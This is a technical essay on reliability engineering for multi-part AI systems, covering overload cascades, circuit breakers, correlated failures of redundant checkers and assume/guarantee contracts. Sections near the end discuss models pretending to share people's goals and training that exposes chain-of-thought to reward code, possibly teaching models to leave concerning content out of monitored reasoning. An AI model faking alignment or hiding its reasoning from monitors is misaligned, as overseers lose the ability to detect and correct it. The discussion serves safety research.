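The type of task had a much clearer effect. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate questions, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents. In a planning game where each move depends on the last, centralised teams scored 50.3% lower than single agents and independent teams scored 70% lower. On command-line tasks, centralised teams scored 19.2% lower, while independent teams scored slightly higher. An orchestrator can stop errors, but it also uses effort that the task may need.

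### Overload and failures that outlast their cause

Overload can spread through a system even when its parts send each other no wrong answers. Suppose three regions, each a group of data centres, share the requests for a model, and each runs at 60% of its capacity. If one region fails and its requests move to the other two, those run at 90%. If one of them then fails, the load on the last region rises to 180% of its capacity.

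With n regions at a load u, the load after f of them fail is:

n × u / (n − f)

Three regions can absorb the loss of one only if each normally runs below 67% of capacity, and the loss of two only if each runs below 33%. Even 60% may be too high in practice, because losing one region then raises the load on the other two to 90%. In the simplest model of a queue, a request at load u takes on average 1 / (1 − u) times as long as it would on an idle server, which is 2.5 times at 60% and ten times at 90%. If callers give up after five times the normal delay, many requests in the two remaining regions will fail before either region is full.

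Retries can keep a system down after the original fault has gone. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 70, and every client that gets no answer in time tries once more. A fault stops the server for a minute, so every request fails and is retried once, which raises the load to 140. By the time the fault ends, a long queue has formed. When the server reaches a request, the client has already stopped waiting for it, so the work is wasted. The clients keep retrying, and the load stays at 140.

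Bronson and colleagues call this a metastable failure (*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, 2021). A trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop, here the retries, keeps it there even after the trigger is fixed. Operators have to break the loop, for example by turning off retries, which brings the load back to 70 and lets the queue drain. The server could also discard requests that have waited too long, or clients could limit retries to 10% of their requests, which would keep the load at 77 or below.

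### Sentry's outage of 21 February 2026

Sentry sells software that tracks errors in other companies' programs. Its AI agent, Seer, summarises each new error and suggests repairs. On 21 February 2026, between 80% and 90% of requests for these summaries failed in the European Union, and Seer logged more than 40,000 errors. Dubey gives the company's account in *Seer fixes Seer*.

The summaries came from a small Gemini model on Google's cloud. Sentry had paid for reserved capacity in one European region and was using only about 12% of it. In several other regions it paid per request, and Google guaranteed nothing when demand was high.

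Sentry's software also stopped using a region for a while after six failures within a short period. A failed call typically takes two to four seconds to return, and a session with Seer can involve 50 to 100 calls. If every call first tried a failing region, a session could take 100 to 400 seconds longer.

The region with reserved capacity was supposed to be exempt from this blocklist. Sentry's engineers had written the exemption into the code for the United States. They later reserved capacity in Europe, after extra load had caused a wave of refused requests. They forgot to add the exemption there, but the omission caused no problems for months.

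On 21 February Google's model became intermittently unavailable. Some calls to the reserved region timed out, and after six failures the software blocklisted the region, although most calls there were still succeeding. All the traffic moved to the pay-per-request regions, which could not handle it and refused requests. The software blocklisted each of these regions after six failures too, and within minutes it had no European region left to call.

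Without the safeguard, Google's incident would have caused a minor slowdown. The safeguard turned it into an outage by moving traffic from regions with ample capacity to regions with too little. A containment safeguard can cause a cascade because it evaluates each region separately, while every region it removes adds load to the rest.

The fix took six lines of code, and failures returned to their usual level within minutes. Google's trouble may still have been going on then, so it isn't clear whether the outage would also have outlasted its trigger. Seer itself helped with the diagnosis by tracing the errors to the blocklist, but a person had to point out that this region should never have been on it.

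The threshold was also a poor test of health because it ignored how many calls a region handled in the period. Six failures in 1,000 calls is a 99.4% success rate, but six in eight means the region has nearly stopped working. Sentry had set the threshold months earlier for a different load, and is replacing it with one based on the failure rate.

Blocking regions based on their failure rate could still remove every region during a widespread fault, so the software also needs a rule for when few regions remain. It could refuse to block more than one region in three, or keep using the region with the fewest failures. Calls would then be slow or sometimes fail, which is better than failing every time.

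### Circuit breakers and separate resource pools

Sentry's blocklist is a form of circuit breaker, software that stops calls to a part after too many failures. Callers get a prepared reply instead of waiting. After a pause, the breaker lets some calls through to test whether the part has recovered.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, measured how well breakers and other containment devices work. They classified 150 incidents in systems with several AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from unnamed companies. They then built a test system of six components, including a retriever, a language model and a tool executor, and injected 23 kinds of fault. They ran each fault 100 times with each device and 100 times without it.

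| Device | Effect in the test system | Cost in the test system |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | A failure reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8, a fall of 89% | Under 2 milliseconds per call, and 30 seconds of fallback replies after each trip |
| Separate resource pools | 28% of simultaneous requests suffered instead of 78%, a fall of 64% | 18% more memory at peak |
| Quality checks between parts | Caught 73% of silent degradation before it reached users | A median of 120 milliseconds per request |

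Systems with three or more devices recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Basic monitoring is a weak baseline because many companies already retry failed calls after increasing delays. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they did not test against this practice.

All the effects come from one small system under controlled conditions, and the researchers chose the faults to match their own classification. The 53 company incidents come from only a few organisations, and outsiders can't check them. The percentages are reasonable evidence that the devices work as intended, but a builder should not expect the same numbers from a system with 40 parts.

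Their breaker trips after five failures in 30 seconds, so it has the same weakness as Sentry's. This weakness could have appeared in the test system only if one of the 23 faults happened to combine heavy traffic with a few harmless failures.

A breaker also needs a safe fallback. The shop's assistant currently falls back to releasing any reply that the output checker hasn't processed within two seconds. That may be tolerable for a question about opening hours, but it lets replies go out unchecked when the checker is failing. For refunds, the assistant should hold the request for a person. Customers will wait longer while the checker is down, but the tool runner won't pay refunds that nobody has checked.

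Separate resource pools prevent one part from using up what another needs. In the incidents that Paul and Nandy collected, a program often held memory while it waited for a slow tool. In eight of ten such cases, a single slow tool cut the whole system's output by 60% to 80% within minutes. With a separate pool for tool calls, the rest of the system could have kept working.

The shop could give the encoder and the checker separate graphics processors instead of a shared one, but more capacity would sit idle. If each part usually needs 40 units but sometimes 80, a shared pool of 120 is enough as long as the peaks don't coincide, while separate pools need 160 in total. It makes sense to start by separating parts where one is a safeguard for the other.

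### Silent degradation

A circuit breaker that counts failed calls can't react to silent degradation, because every call still succeeds. Paul and Nandy found silent degradation in 51% of the incidents they studied. Teams took 4.2 days on average to notice it, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The study included only incidents with a documented cause, which leaves out degradation that no one noticed, so the 51% figure may not apply to failures in general.

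One of the company incidents closely resembles the shop's mistaken refund. A scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a newer embedding model, while the program that encoded users' questions kept the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved passages fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned the usual number of passages, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant passages. The mismatch lasted nine days, until a user complained.

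A quality check between the retriever and the language model could have caught the mismatch immediately. The check in Paul and Nandy's test system required an average similarity of at least 0.62. But different encoders produce different ranges of scores, so a new encoder might retrieve better passages and still score below the old threshold. The team has to set a new threshold for each encoder, so the check is another part that depends on the encoder's version.

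Format checks don't help much with this problem. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested a three-stage pipeline on 60 cases based on consumer complaints. The first stage made a decision, the second audited it, and the third handled escalation. Each case came with clean evidence and three damaged versions of it, one overcompressed, one incomplete and one contradictory.

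Damaged evidence lowered the success rate in all nine comparisons of a stage with its clean version. The share of outputs in the correct format rose in all nine, though three of those increases could have been due to chance. Among correctly formatted outputs, the audit stage detected the damage every time, but the escalation stage never recovered from it. The study covers one run of one model, and much of the scoring came from the model's own output. Even so, it shows how detecting the damage every time can fail to improve the result if the next stage has no way to get better evidence.

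### Detecting an error and blocking it

Detecting an error limits its spread only if something then stops it. Xie and colleagues tested this with a program that reads every message between agents. The program splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends any claim that contradicts these back to the agent that wrote it, and can look up evidence for uncertain claims.

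With no protection, 2.2% of final results were free of the planted error. The full program in its strictest setting raised this to 94%, averaged over three frameworks and three ways of wording the error. With detection still running but blocking removed, 3.1% of results were free of the error, and the program used almost five times as much text as with no protection.

Blocking an error can also stop the work. One rival method kept the error out of 79% of results, but only 11% of its runs produced a result that was both clean and usable. A system that never answers spreads no errors, so a test of any containment method should measure how often results are usable as well as how often they are clean.

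The program's cost depends on how many uncertain claims it investigates.

| Setting | Uncertain claims it investigates | Results free of the error | Tokens per clean, usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | None | 89% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | Those from agents that many others rely on | 93% | 30,844 |
| Strict | All | 94% | 57,610 |

Asking each agent to review its own messages kept only 32% of results clean and used 12,749 tokens. The Balanced setting gives almost the same protection as Strict for about half the tokens, which supports putting checks where most agents get their information. The Speed setting is nearly as good on average, but in LangGraph, where everything passes through a central agent, it kept only 58.3% of results clean when the error looked like company policy, compared with 85.8% for Balanced.

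## Checking whether safeguards would fail together

Every check misses some errors, so builders often put a second one behind the first. Suppose the shop's output checker approves 1% of bad refund requests, and the shop adds another checker with the same miss rate, which uses a model from a different company. The usual calculation multiplies the two rates:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Only one bad request in 10,000 would then get past both checkers if they failed independently. Independence here means that the second checker is no more likely to miss a bad request the first one missed than any other bad request.

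The shop has no reason to expect that. Both checkers compare requests with the passages that the retriever returns. When the retriever returned the old promotion with its 60-day limit, the output checker approved the refund, and a second checker would have found the same limit there. The checkers would fail together because they use the same evidence, not because one passes an error to the other, as happens when agents rely on each other's notes.

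According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, engineers borrowed the idea of redundant software from hardware, where spare parts had worked well. Two processors usually wear out at different times, so a spare helps a great deal. Programs fail because of design mistakes rather than wear, and two designers may well make the same mistake.

### The beta-factor model

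Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to add a shared cause to the calculation. Let p be the miss rate of each check, and let β be the fraction of its misses that come from a cause affecting both checks. The remaining misses are independent. The chance that both checks miss is then:

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If each checker misses 1% and a tenth of the misses share a cause, this gives:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

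About 0.11% of bad requests get past both checkers, eleven times as many as simple multiplication gives. The table shows what happens to a million bad requests as the shop adds checkers, assuming the shared cause affects every checker.

| Checkers | Requests missed if independent | Requests missed if β is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 100 | 1,081 |
| Three | 1 | 1,001 |

The third checker helps very little because the shared cause accounts for more than nine in ten of the requests that get past two checkers. Halving each checker's independent misses would also help very little, reducing the total from 1,081 to 1,020, whereas halving β would reduce it to 590.

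A less accurate check can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the shop can add either a second model or a simple rule that compares the order date with the 30-day limit. The second model misses 1% of bad requests, half of them for the same reasons as the first model. The rule misses 10%, for unrelated reasons. With the second model, 0.5% of bad requests get past both checks, compared with 0.1% with the rule.

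Checks can also fail together without a single shared cause, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 2% of bad requests are so confusing that each of two checkers misses half of them, and both checkers catch everything else. Each checker then misses 1% of all bad requests. Even if their misses on the confusing requests are independent, both checkers miss a quarter of those requests, or 0.5% of all bad requests. That is 50 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

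### Measuring the overlap

The shop can estimate the overlap by planting bad requests and running both checkers on every one. These are invented results for 10,000 requests:

| | Second checker catches it | Second checker misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First checker catches it | 9,811 | 89 |
| First checker misses it | 89 | 11 |

Each checker misses 100 requests, or 1%. If their misses were independent, about one request would get past both, but here 11 do. The second checker therefore misses 11% of the requests that get past the first, which is the rate that matters in use. A team that tested the second checker only on its own set of cases would report 1%.

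A smaller test could easily miss the problem. With 1,000 planted requests, the shop would expect only about one joint miss even if β were 0.1, and about a third of such tests would find none. The problem is harder to detect when the checks are more reliable. If each check missed one case in 100,000 and the misses were independent, both would miss the same case only once in ten billion cases. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires, and that the other arguments for it are too weak.

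The planted cases also have to include the kinds of error that both checks miss. A tester who never thought to include an expired promotion would find little overlap in what the shop's checkers miss.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson ran the classic experiment on independence in 1984 and published the full journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. They studied a method in which people write several versions of a program separately and a voter accepts the majority's output. Safety-critical systems already used variants of this method. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much, and a railway system around Gothenburg turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. Such a system stays safe unless both programs make the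 same mistake.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared the results with those of another program that they had good reason to trust.

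Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 126. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together less than once on average.

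Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after a computer rounds the numbers. More than one overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the programmers' mathematics and found nothing wrong with the specification. The group's most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

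Voting still made failures about 17 times less frequent. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives an average failure rate of 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for groups of three that voted. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been about 0.0001%. The experiment is therefore evidence against trusting a figure calculated by multiplying the programs' failure rates, but it doesn't show that a second or third version is useless.

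The reply answered Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students, who had argued that the experiment's results reflected its classroom programmers and casual process. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also said that identical faults had been rare in their own experiment, in which the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance included one identical pair.

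Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested how often programs failed together. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test this, by running 20 programs, developed by a process much like UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs. It also rejected independence.

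Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, which is that programs do not fail independently. It remained unclear whether a stricter development process would reduce the overlap, because nobody had compared two processes on the same problem. The UCLA figures give a small reason to doubt that it would. Testers and inspectors found 11 more faults after acceptance, and these also included an identical pair, so testing may be less effective at removing shared faults than other faults.

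*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It combines 23 models with three programming languages and finds that voting groups are more reliable on average than single programs. The students' programs also improved with voting, even though they were far from independent, so this gain doesn't show that the agents make different mistakes.

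### When different language models make the same mistakes

Using another company's model for the second checker gives less protection than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

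Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them. If the shop upgrades both its checkers, each will probably make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be the same.

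The 60% figure measures how often two answers match when both are wrong. It doesn't include how often both are wrong, so it isn't an estimate of β. Matching matters most in a system that compares answers, because two different wrong answers would at least show that something had gone wrong. When checkers only approve or reject, an error gets through whenever they all miss it.

Shared errors also distort tests of the checkers. Many companies use one language model to judge another's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. This happens because a judge that makes the same error as the model marks the wrong answer as correct. They recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against answers known to be right.

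Taking a vote among more models has the same weakness. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, an October 2026 benchmark of 15 models, reports that the vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Weaker models may also have pulled the vote's accuracy below that of the best model.

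For forecasts, the overlap can be expressed as a number of independent advisers. If n forecasters have errors with an average correlation of r, their average is about as useful as that of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. By this formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and at 0.2 three people would be worth about 2.1 independent forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

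Two models may give the same wrong answer because it is an easy mistake to make on that question, or because the models are alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to tell these causes apart. Each model answers every question five times, and the method counts how often two models give the same wrong answer. It then compares that count with the number predicted from the other models' wrong answers to the same questions. If a pair agrees on wrong answers much more often than predicted, the two models have something in common beyond the difficulty of the questions, and they would be a poor choice for the shop's two checkers.

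### Whether AI safety methods share failure conditions

Companies also combine methods to make the models themselves safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether these methods would fail under the same conditions. They begin with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in ten billion cases. If the methods always fail together, the combination fails 10% of the time, which is worse than one method that fails 1% of the time.

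They then take seven methods and seven conditions, and judge for each pair whether the condition could make the method fail. Three of the methods are close to how companies train models today. People rate a model's outputs, another AI model rates them, or a weaker model supervises a stronger one. By Dung and Mai's assessment, all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- Capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
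- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share people's goals.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer turns out to be hardly easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

A company that used all three would still have no protection designed for any of the five. Debate and representation engineering make a better combination. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, these two methods clearly share only the last condition. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on methods that fail under different conditions than existing ones do, even if the new methods are less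 reliable individually. The calculation with the shop's date rule supports this recommendation.

Dung and Mai's table is limited evidence that two methods would fail together, because methods can share a condition without failing on the same occasions. They count a condition if it gives a method a "non-negligible chance" of failing, which could mean one chance in 20 or one in two. The table contains judgments rather than measurements, and it doesn't always match the text. For example, they mark a method called iterated amplification as not prone to collusion between AI systems in the table, but write in the text that it may be.

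Dung and Mai's comparison also leaves out monitoring, safety tests and other controls on a trained model. They expect these to be useful additions because such controls work so differently from training methods. But a monitor is a separate safeguard only if training doesn't alter the evidence it relies on.

### Reward code that could see the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and companies can monitor it for signs of trouble. If the code or model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning can read this reasoning, training may change what the language model writes there, making it weaker evidence of what that model is doing. A team that monitors reasoning therefore relies on every training team to keep it away from the scorers.

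Both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that this dependency had failed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error let the reward code see the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited group of customers, in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

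Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The company otherwise tries to keep its monitors separate from training, much as researchers keep test data separate from training data. It also says that reading a model's reasoning isn't, in general, a reliable way to detect harmful attempts, so its safety case didn't depend mainly on this safeguard.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was more critical. It points out that a separate technical error had already exposed reasoning in a much smaller part of Opus 4.6's training. Claude Opus 4 had also been affected, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this kind of training. Redwood, which has no inside view of the company, guesses that many groups were building training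 environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. The repeated incidents are consistent with this guess.

Redwood also suggests that someone could have found the larger error by reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received. If 8% of samples contain reasoning, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For the earlier Opus 4.6 error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, the chance is at most 1%. The reader would also need to know that the reward code should not receive reasoning. A more thorough test, which is a form of fault injection, is to change only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and see whether the score changes. This test can run automatically on every new environment.

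OpenAI found its own case similarly, by building a system to detect such exposure automatically and running it on past training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the models that scored training attempts had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models, including in 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood had earlier praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake, which shows how little outsiders can tell about a dependency inside a company.

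OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably hadn't made the models' reasoning much less useful for monitoring. It found no easily measurable change in the scores when the scoring models could see the reasoning. Its measure of how well a monitor can work from a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unaffected, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI has released data and code for its monitorability tests, although some of the tests depend on private or restricted data.

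Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the news would otherwise have raised. Some doubt remains because OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that access to the reasoning changed the scores in 1% of cases, and a training run is so large that even a weak influence might add up. The models could also have stopped mentioning something rare but important without changing a broad measure. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, with a chance of perhaps 3%, that the models had learned to leave out concerning things of this kind.

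All but one of OpenAI's experiments with deliberate exposure involved more affected samples than any of the released models did. Redwood found the experiments convincing for the properties they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but wanted similar experiments on rarer and more serious content. It also said OpenAI's case would not persuade a reader who suspected the company of choosing its evidence selectively.

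One error of this kind can affect several generations of models, because companies train new models partly on text from older ones. Redwood warns that a later model might inherit reasoning that is harder to monitor, even if the company has fixed its reward code. Comparing a new model with its predecessor might not reveal the problem, since both could have it.

### A checklist for independence

Knight and Leveson doubted that designers could rely on chance to make two programs different. They noted that hardware engineers look for ways parts could fail together and change the design. A builder can do the same for each pair of safeguards. The table applies six questions to the shop's two checkers.

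| Shared cause | Question | The shop's two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do both read the same inputs, or did both learn from the same labelled examples? | Both read the retrieved passages |
| Base model | Do both use the same model or related ones? | The models come from different companies, but may still make the same mistakes |
| Supplier | Could one outside company's failure affect both? | Both models run on the same cloud service |
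| Infrastructure | Do both depend on the same servers, drivers, accounts or time limits? | One faulty driver could stop both |
| Assumptions | What must be true for each to work, and who could make it false? | Both assume that the retrieved help pages are current |
| People | Did the same people design both, or write the tests for both? | One team wrote all the test cases |

A shared supplier can link companies that otherwise work separately. In 2026, test incidents at Meta and Google involved the same outside contractor.

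The question about people applies to testers as well as designers. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that test writers may have the same blind spots as the programmers. The shop could ask someone who built neither checker to write some of the planted requests. Assumptions are the hardest to find in this way because each team may know only its own. This is one reason for teams to analyse hazards jointly.

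A "yes" answer shows where to test. The shop can put an outdated passage in the results, stop the cloud service or install the faulty driver on a test server, and count how many checks fail each time. If both checkers approve a refund because of the outdated passage, replacing one of them with the date rule removes that shared cause, because the rule uses the order date from the order system and not the passages. The rule is correct only while the limit is 30 days, so whoever changes the returns policy also has to update the rule.

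## Writing assumptions into interfaces

The shop's date rule works only while customers have 30 days to return an order, and whoever changes the returns policy may never have heard of the rule. A contract is an interface that states such assumptions about a module's surroundings, along with what the module guarantees if they hold. Many interfaces state only the guarantees. The encoder's interface guaranteed 768 numbers for each question but didn't state that the index had to use the same encoder version.

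### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers developed contract theory for systems that combine software with machinery, and Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, in *Contracts for System Design*, give a book-length account of it. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, present a software tool that calculates with contracts. They define a contract as a pair of sets:

C = (A, G)

The members of these sets are behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete record of one run, such as the question, the passages returned and the time taken. A contains every behaviour in which the assumptions hold, and G every behaviour in which the guarantees hold. If M is the set of behaviours a part can produce, the part fulfils the contract when:

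M ∩ A ⊆ G

A part must meet its guarantees whenever its assumptions hold, but it may do anything when they fail. For example, if a retriever is guaranteed to return good passages on the assumption that questions are in English, returning nonsense for a question in Welsh does not violate the guarantee.

Two contracts are compatible if there are some surroundings in which both parts can do their jobs. The retriever's guarantees can satisfy some of the language model's assumptions, and the rest of the system has to satisfy the others. Let A₁ and G₁ belong to the retriever, let A₂ be the language model's assumptions, and let X be what the rest of the system must supply:

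A₁ ∩ G₁ ∩ X ⊆ A₂

The contracts are compatible if some X makes this true and still leaves at least one possible behaviour on the left. Suppose the language model's contract assumes at most 2,000 words of passages, none more than a day out of date. A retriever that guarantees at most five passages of 400 words meets the length limit. The retriever can return only what the index contains, so X must include a requirement that the index team keep it fresh. If the retriever always sent six passages of 400 words, the total would be 2,400 words, and no X could make the contracts compatible.

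Contracts are harder to combine when the parts depend on each other in a loop. Pacti does not combine two contracts if each part's assumptions depend on the other's output, because each guarantee could then depend on the other, with neither established independently. The shop has a longer loop of this kind, through the language model, the checker and the tool runner.

A part with contract C′ = (A′, G′) may replace one with contract C = (A, G) if two conditions hold:

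A ⊆ A′ and A ∩ G′ ⊆ G

The new part has to work wherever the old one was supposed to work, and keep the old promises there. Engineers call this refinement. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) says the new contract "assumes less and guarantees more", though assuming no more and guaranteeing no less is enough. The larger set A′ represents weaker assumptions because it allows more environments.

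The shop's encoder update breaks the first condition. Suppose it replaces version 7 of the encoder with version 8. Each version assumes an index built with that same version. Neither set of surroundings contains the other, so neither version can replace the other unless the index is rebuilt too, no matter how much better version 8 is at its task.

Incer, Badithela and colleagues explain that a company can divide a requirement for the whole system into contracts, give each contract to a different team, and know in advance that the finished parts will meet the requirement together. The argument for checking parts separately relies on this guarantee, which holds only if the contracts include every assumption that matters.

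### A contract for the shop's retriever

The table gives a contract between the retriever and the language model. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

| Clause | Type | Wording | Can a machine check it at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding version | Assumption | The question's vector and all passage vectors carry the same encoder version | Yes, by comparing labels |
| Questions | Assumption | Each question is in English and has at most 300 words | Yes for length, usually for language |
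| Freshness | Assumption | The index team adds changed help pages within 24 hours and removes expired ones the same day | Partly. It can check the date of the last update, but not whether a page is still true |
| Capacity | Guarantee | At most five passages, of at most 400 words each | Yes |
| Score range | Guarantee | With encoder version 8, the best passage normally scores between 0.60 and 0.90, and the retriever flags any other score | Yes |
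| Relevance | Guarantee | The right passage is among the five for at least 95% of questions, and at least 90% in each product category | No, this needs a sample that people have labelled |
| Failure | Guarantee | Within 300 milliseconds the retriever returns either passages or an error code, never an empty list | Yes |
| Notice of change | Guarantee | The retriever team tells the owners of the language model and the checker ten working days before it changes the encoder version, the ranking or a number in this table | No, but the release software can require their approval |
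| Not promised | | The order of the passages | |

With this contract in force, the customer who asked about her shoes would not have received the mistaken refund. The encoder's new label would not have matched the labels in the index, so the retriever would have returned an error instead of the old promotion. The language model's contract has to cover how it handles that error, for instance by passing the question to a person and never answering from memory. The shop would have had no automatic answers until the index team rebuilt the index, but that failure is visible, has an obvious cause, and is cheaper than paying refunds by mistake.

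A clause can be enforced weakly or strongly. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of enforcement for programs that call a language model. The program may only ask the model to comply, it may check the reply in code, or it may be unable to do the forbidden thing. The shop could limit refunds to $50 with an instruction in the prompt, a check in the tool runner, or an account that can't pay more. It already has such an account, but no contract records that the language model relies on the limit.

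### Why a learned part's guarantee is statistical

Learned components lack exact specifications and are sometimes wrong. A retriever would quickly break a clause that promised the right passage for every question, and the teams would soon ignore the clause. The clause has to promise how often the retriever will return the right passage, and a single wrong passage can't show whether the retriever has met that rate.

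Checking a rate takes more cases than most people expect. Suppose the old assistant resolves 80% of questions and a new version resolves only 77%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The number of cases needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

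The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, this gives:

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,900

With 100 cases per version, the team would have about an 8% chance of detecting the drop. An extra line in an Anthropic prompt caused a drop of this size in April 2026.

Running both versions on the same questions reduces the number needed to detect a drop in accuracy, because only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If 5% of questions go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 600 questions are enough to detect the three-point drop. If the versions differ on 20% of questions, detecting the same drop requires about 1,700. Checking the promise of 90% accuracy in each product category requires more questions still, since every category needs its own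 sample. At a minute per question, one person would take about 48 hours to label 2,900 answers, so the contract should name who does this and how often.

Some clauses need a stricter promise than others. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, separate hard clauses, which an agent must never break, from soft ones, which it may break briefly if it recovers. Their promise has three numbers:

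- p is the lowest acceptable probability that a session keeps the promise.
- δ is the share of soft clauses that the agent may break without having to recover.
- k is the number of steps it has to recover if it breaks more than that.

For the shop, the refund limit would be a hard clause, and the requirement to cite the returns policy would be a soft one. With p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 2, at least 99% of conversations must contain no refund above the limit. In at least 99% of conversations, whenever the assistant falls below meeting 90% of its soft clauses, it must also return to at least 90% within two steps.

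Combining two statistical promises also takes care. If the retriever succeeds on 95% of questions, and the language model answers correctly 97% of the time when it has the right passage, both succeed on 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 92% of questions. The multiplication is valid even if they tend to fail on similar questions, provided the language-model team measured its 97% on questions the retriever gets right. A figure from the team's own test set may not apply to those questions.

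Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether agents' failures are independent, as earlier work had assumed when it multiplied the agents' reliabilities together. Across 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another, two copies of the same model failed together on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company made no further significant difference.

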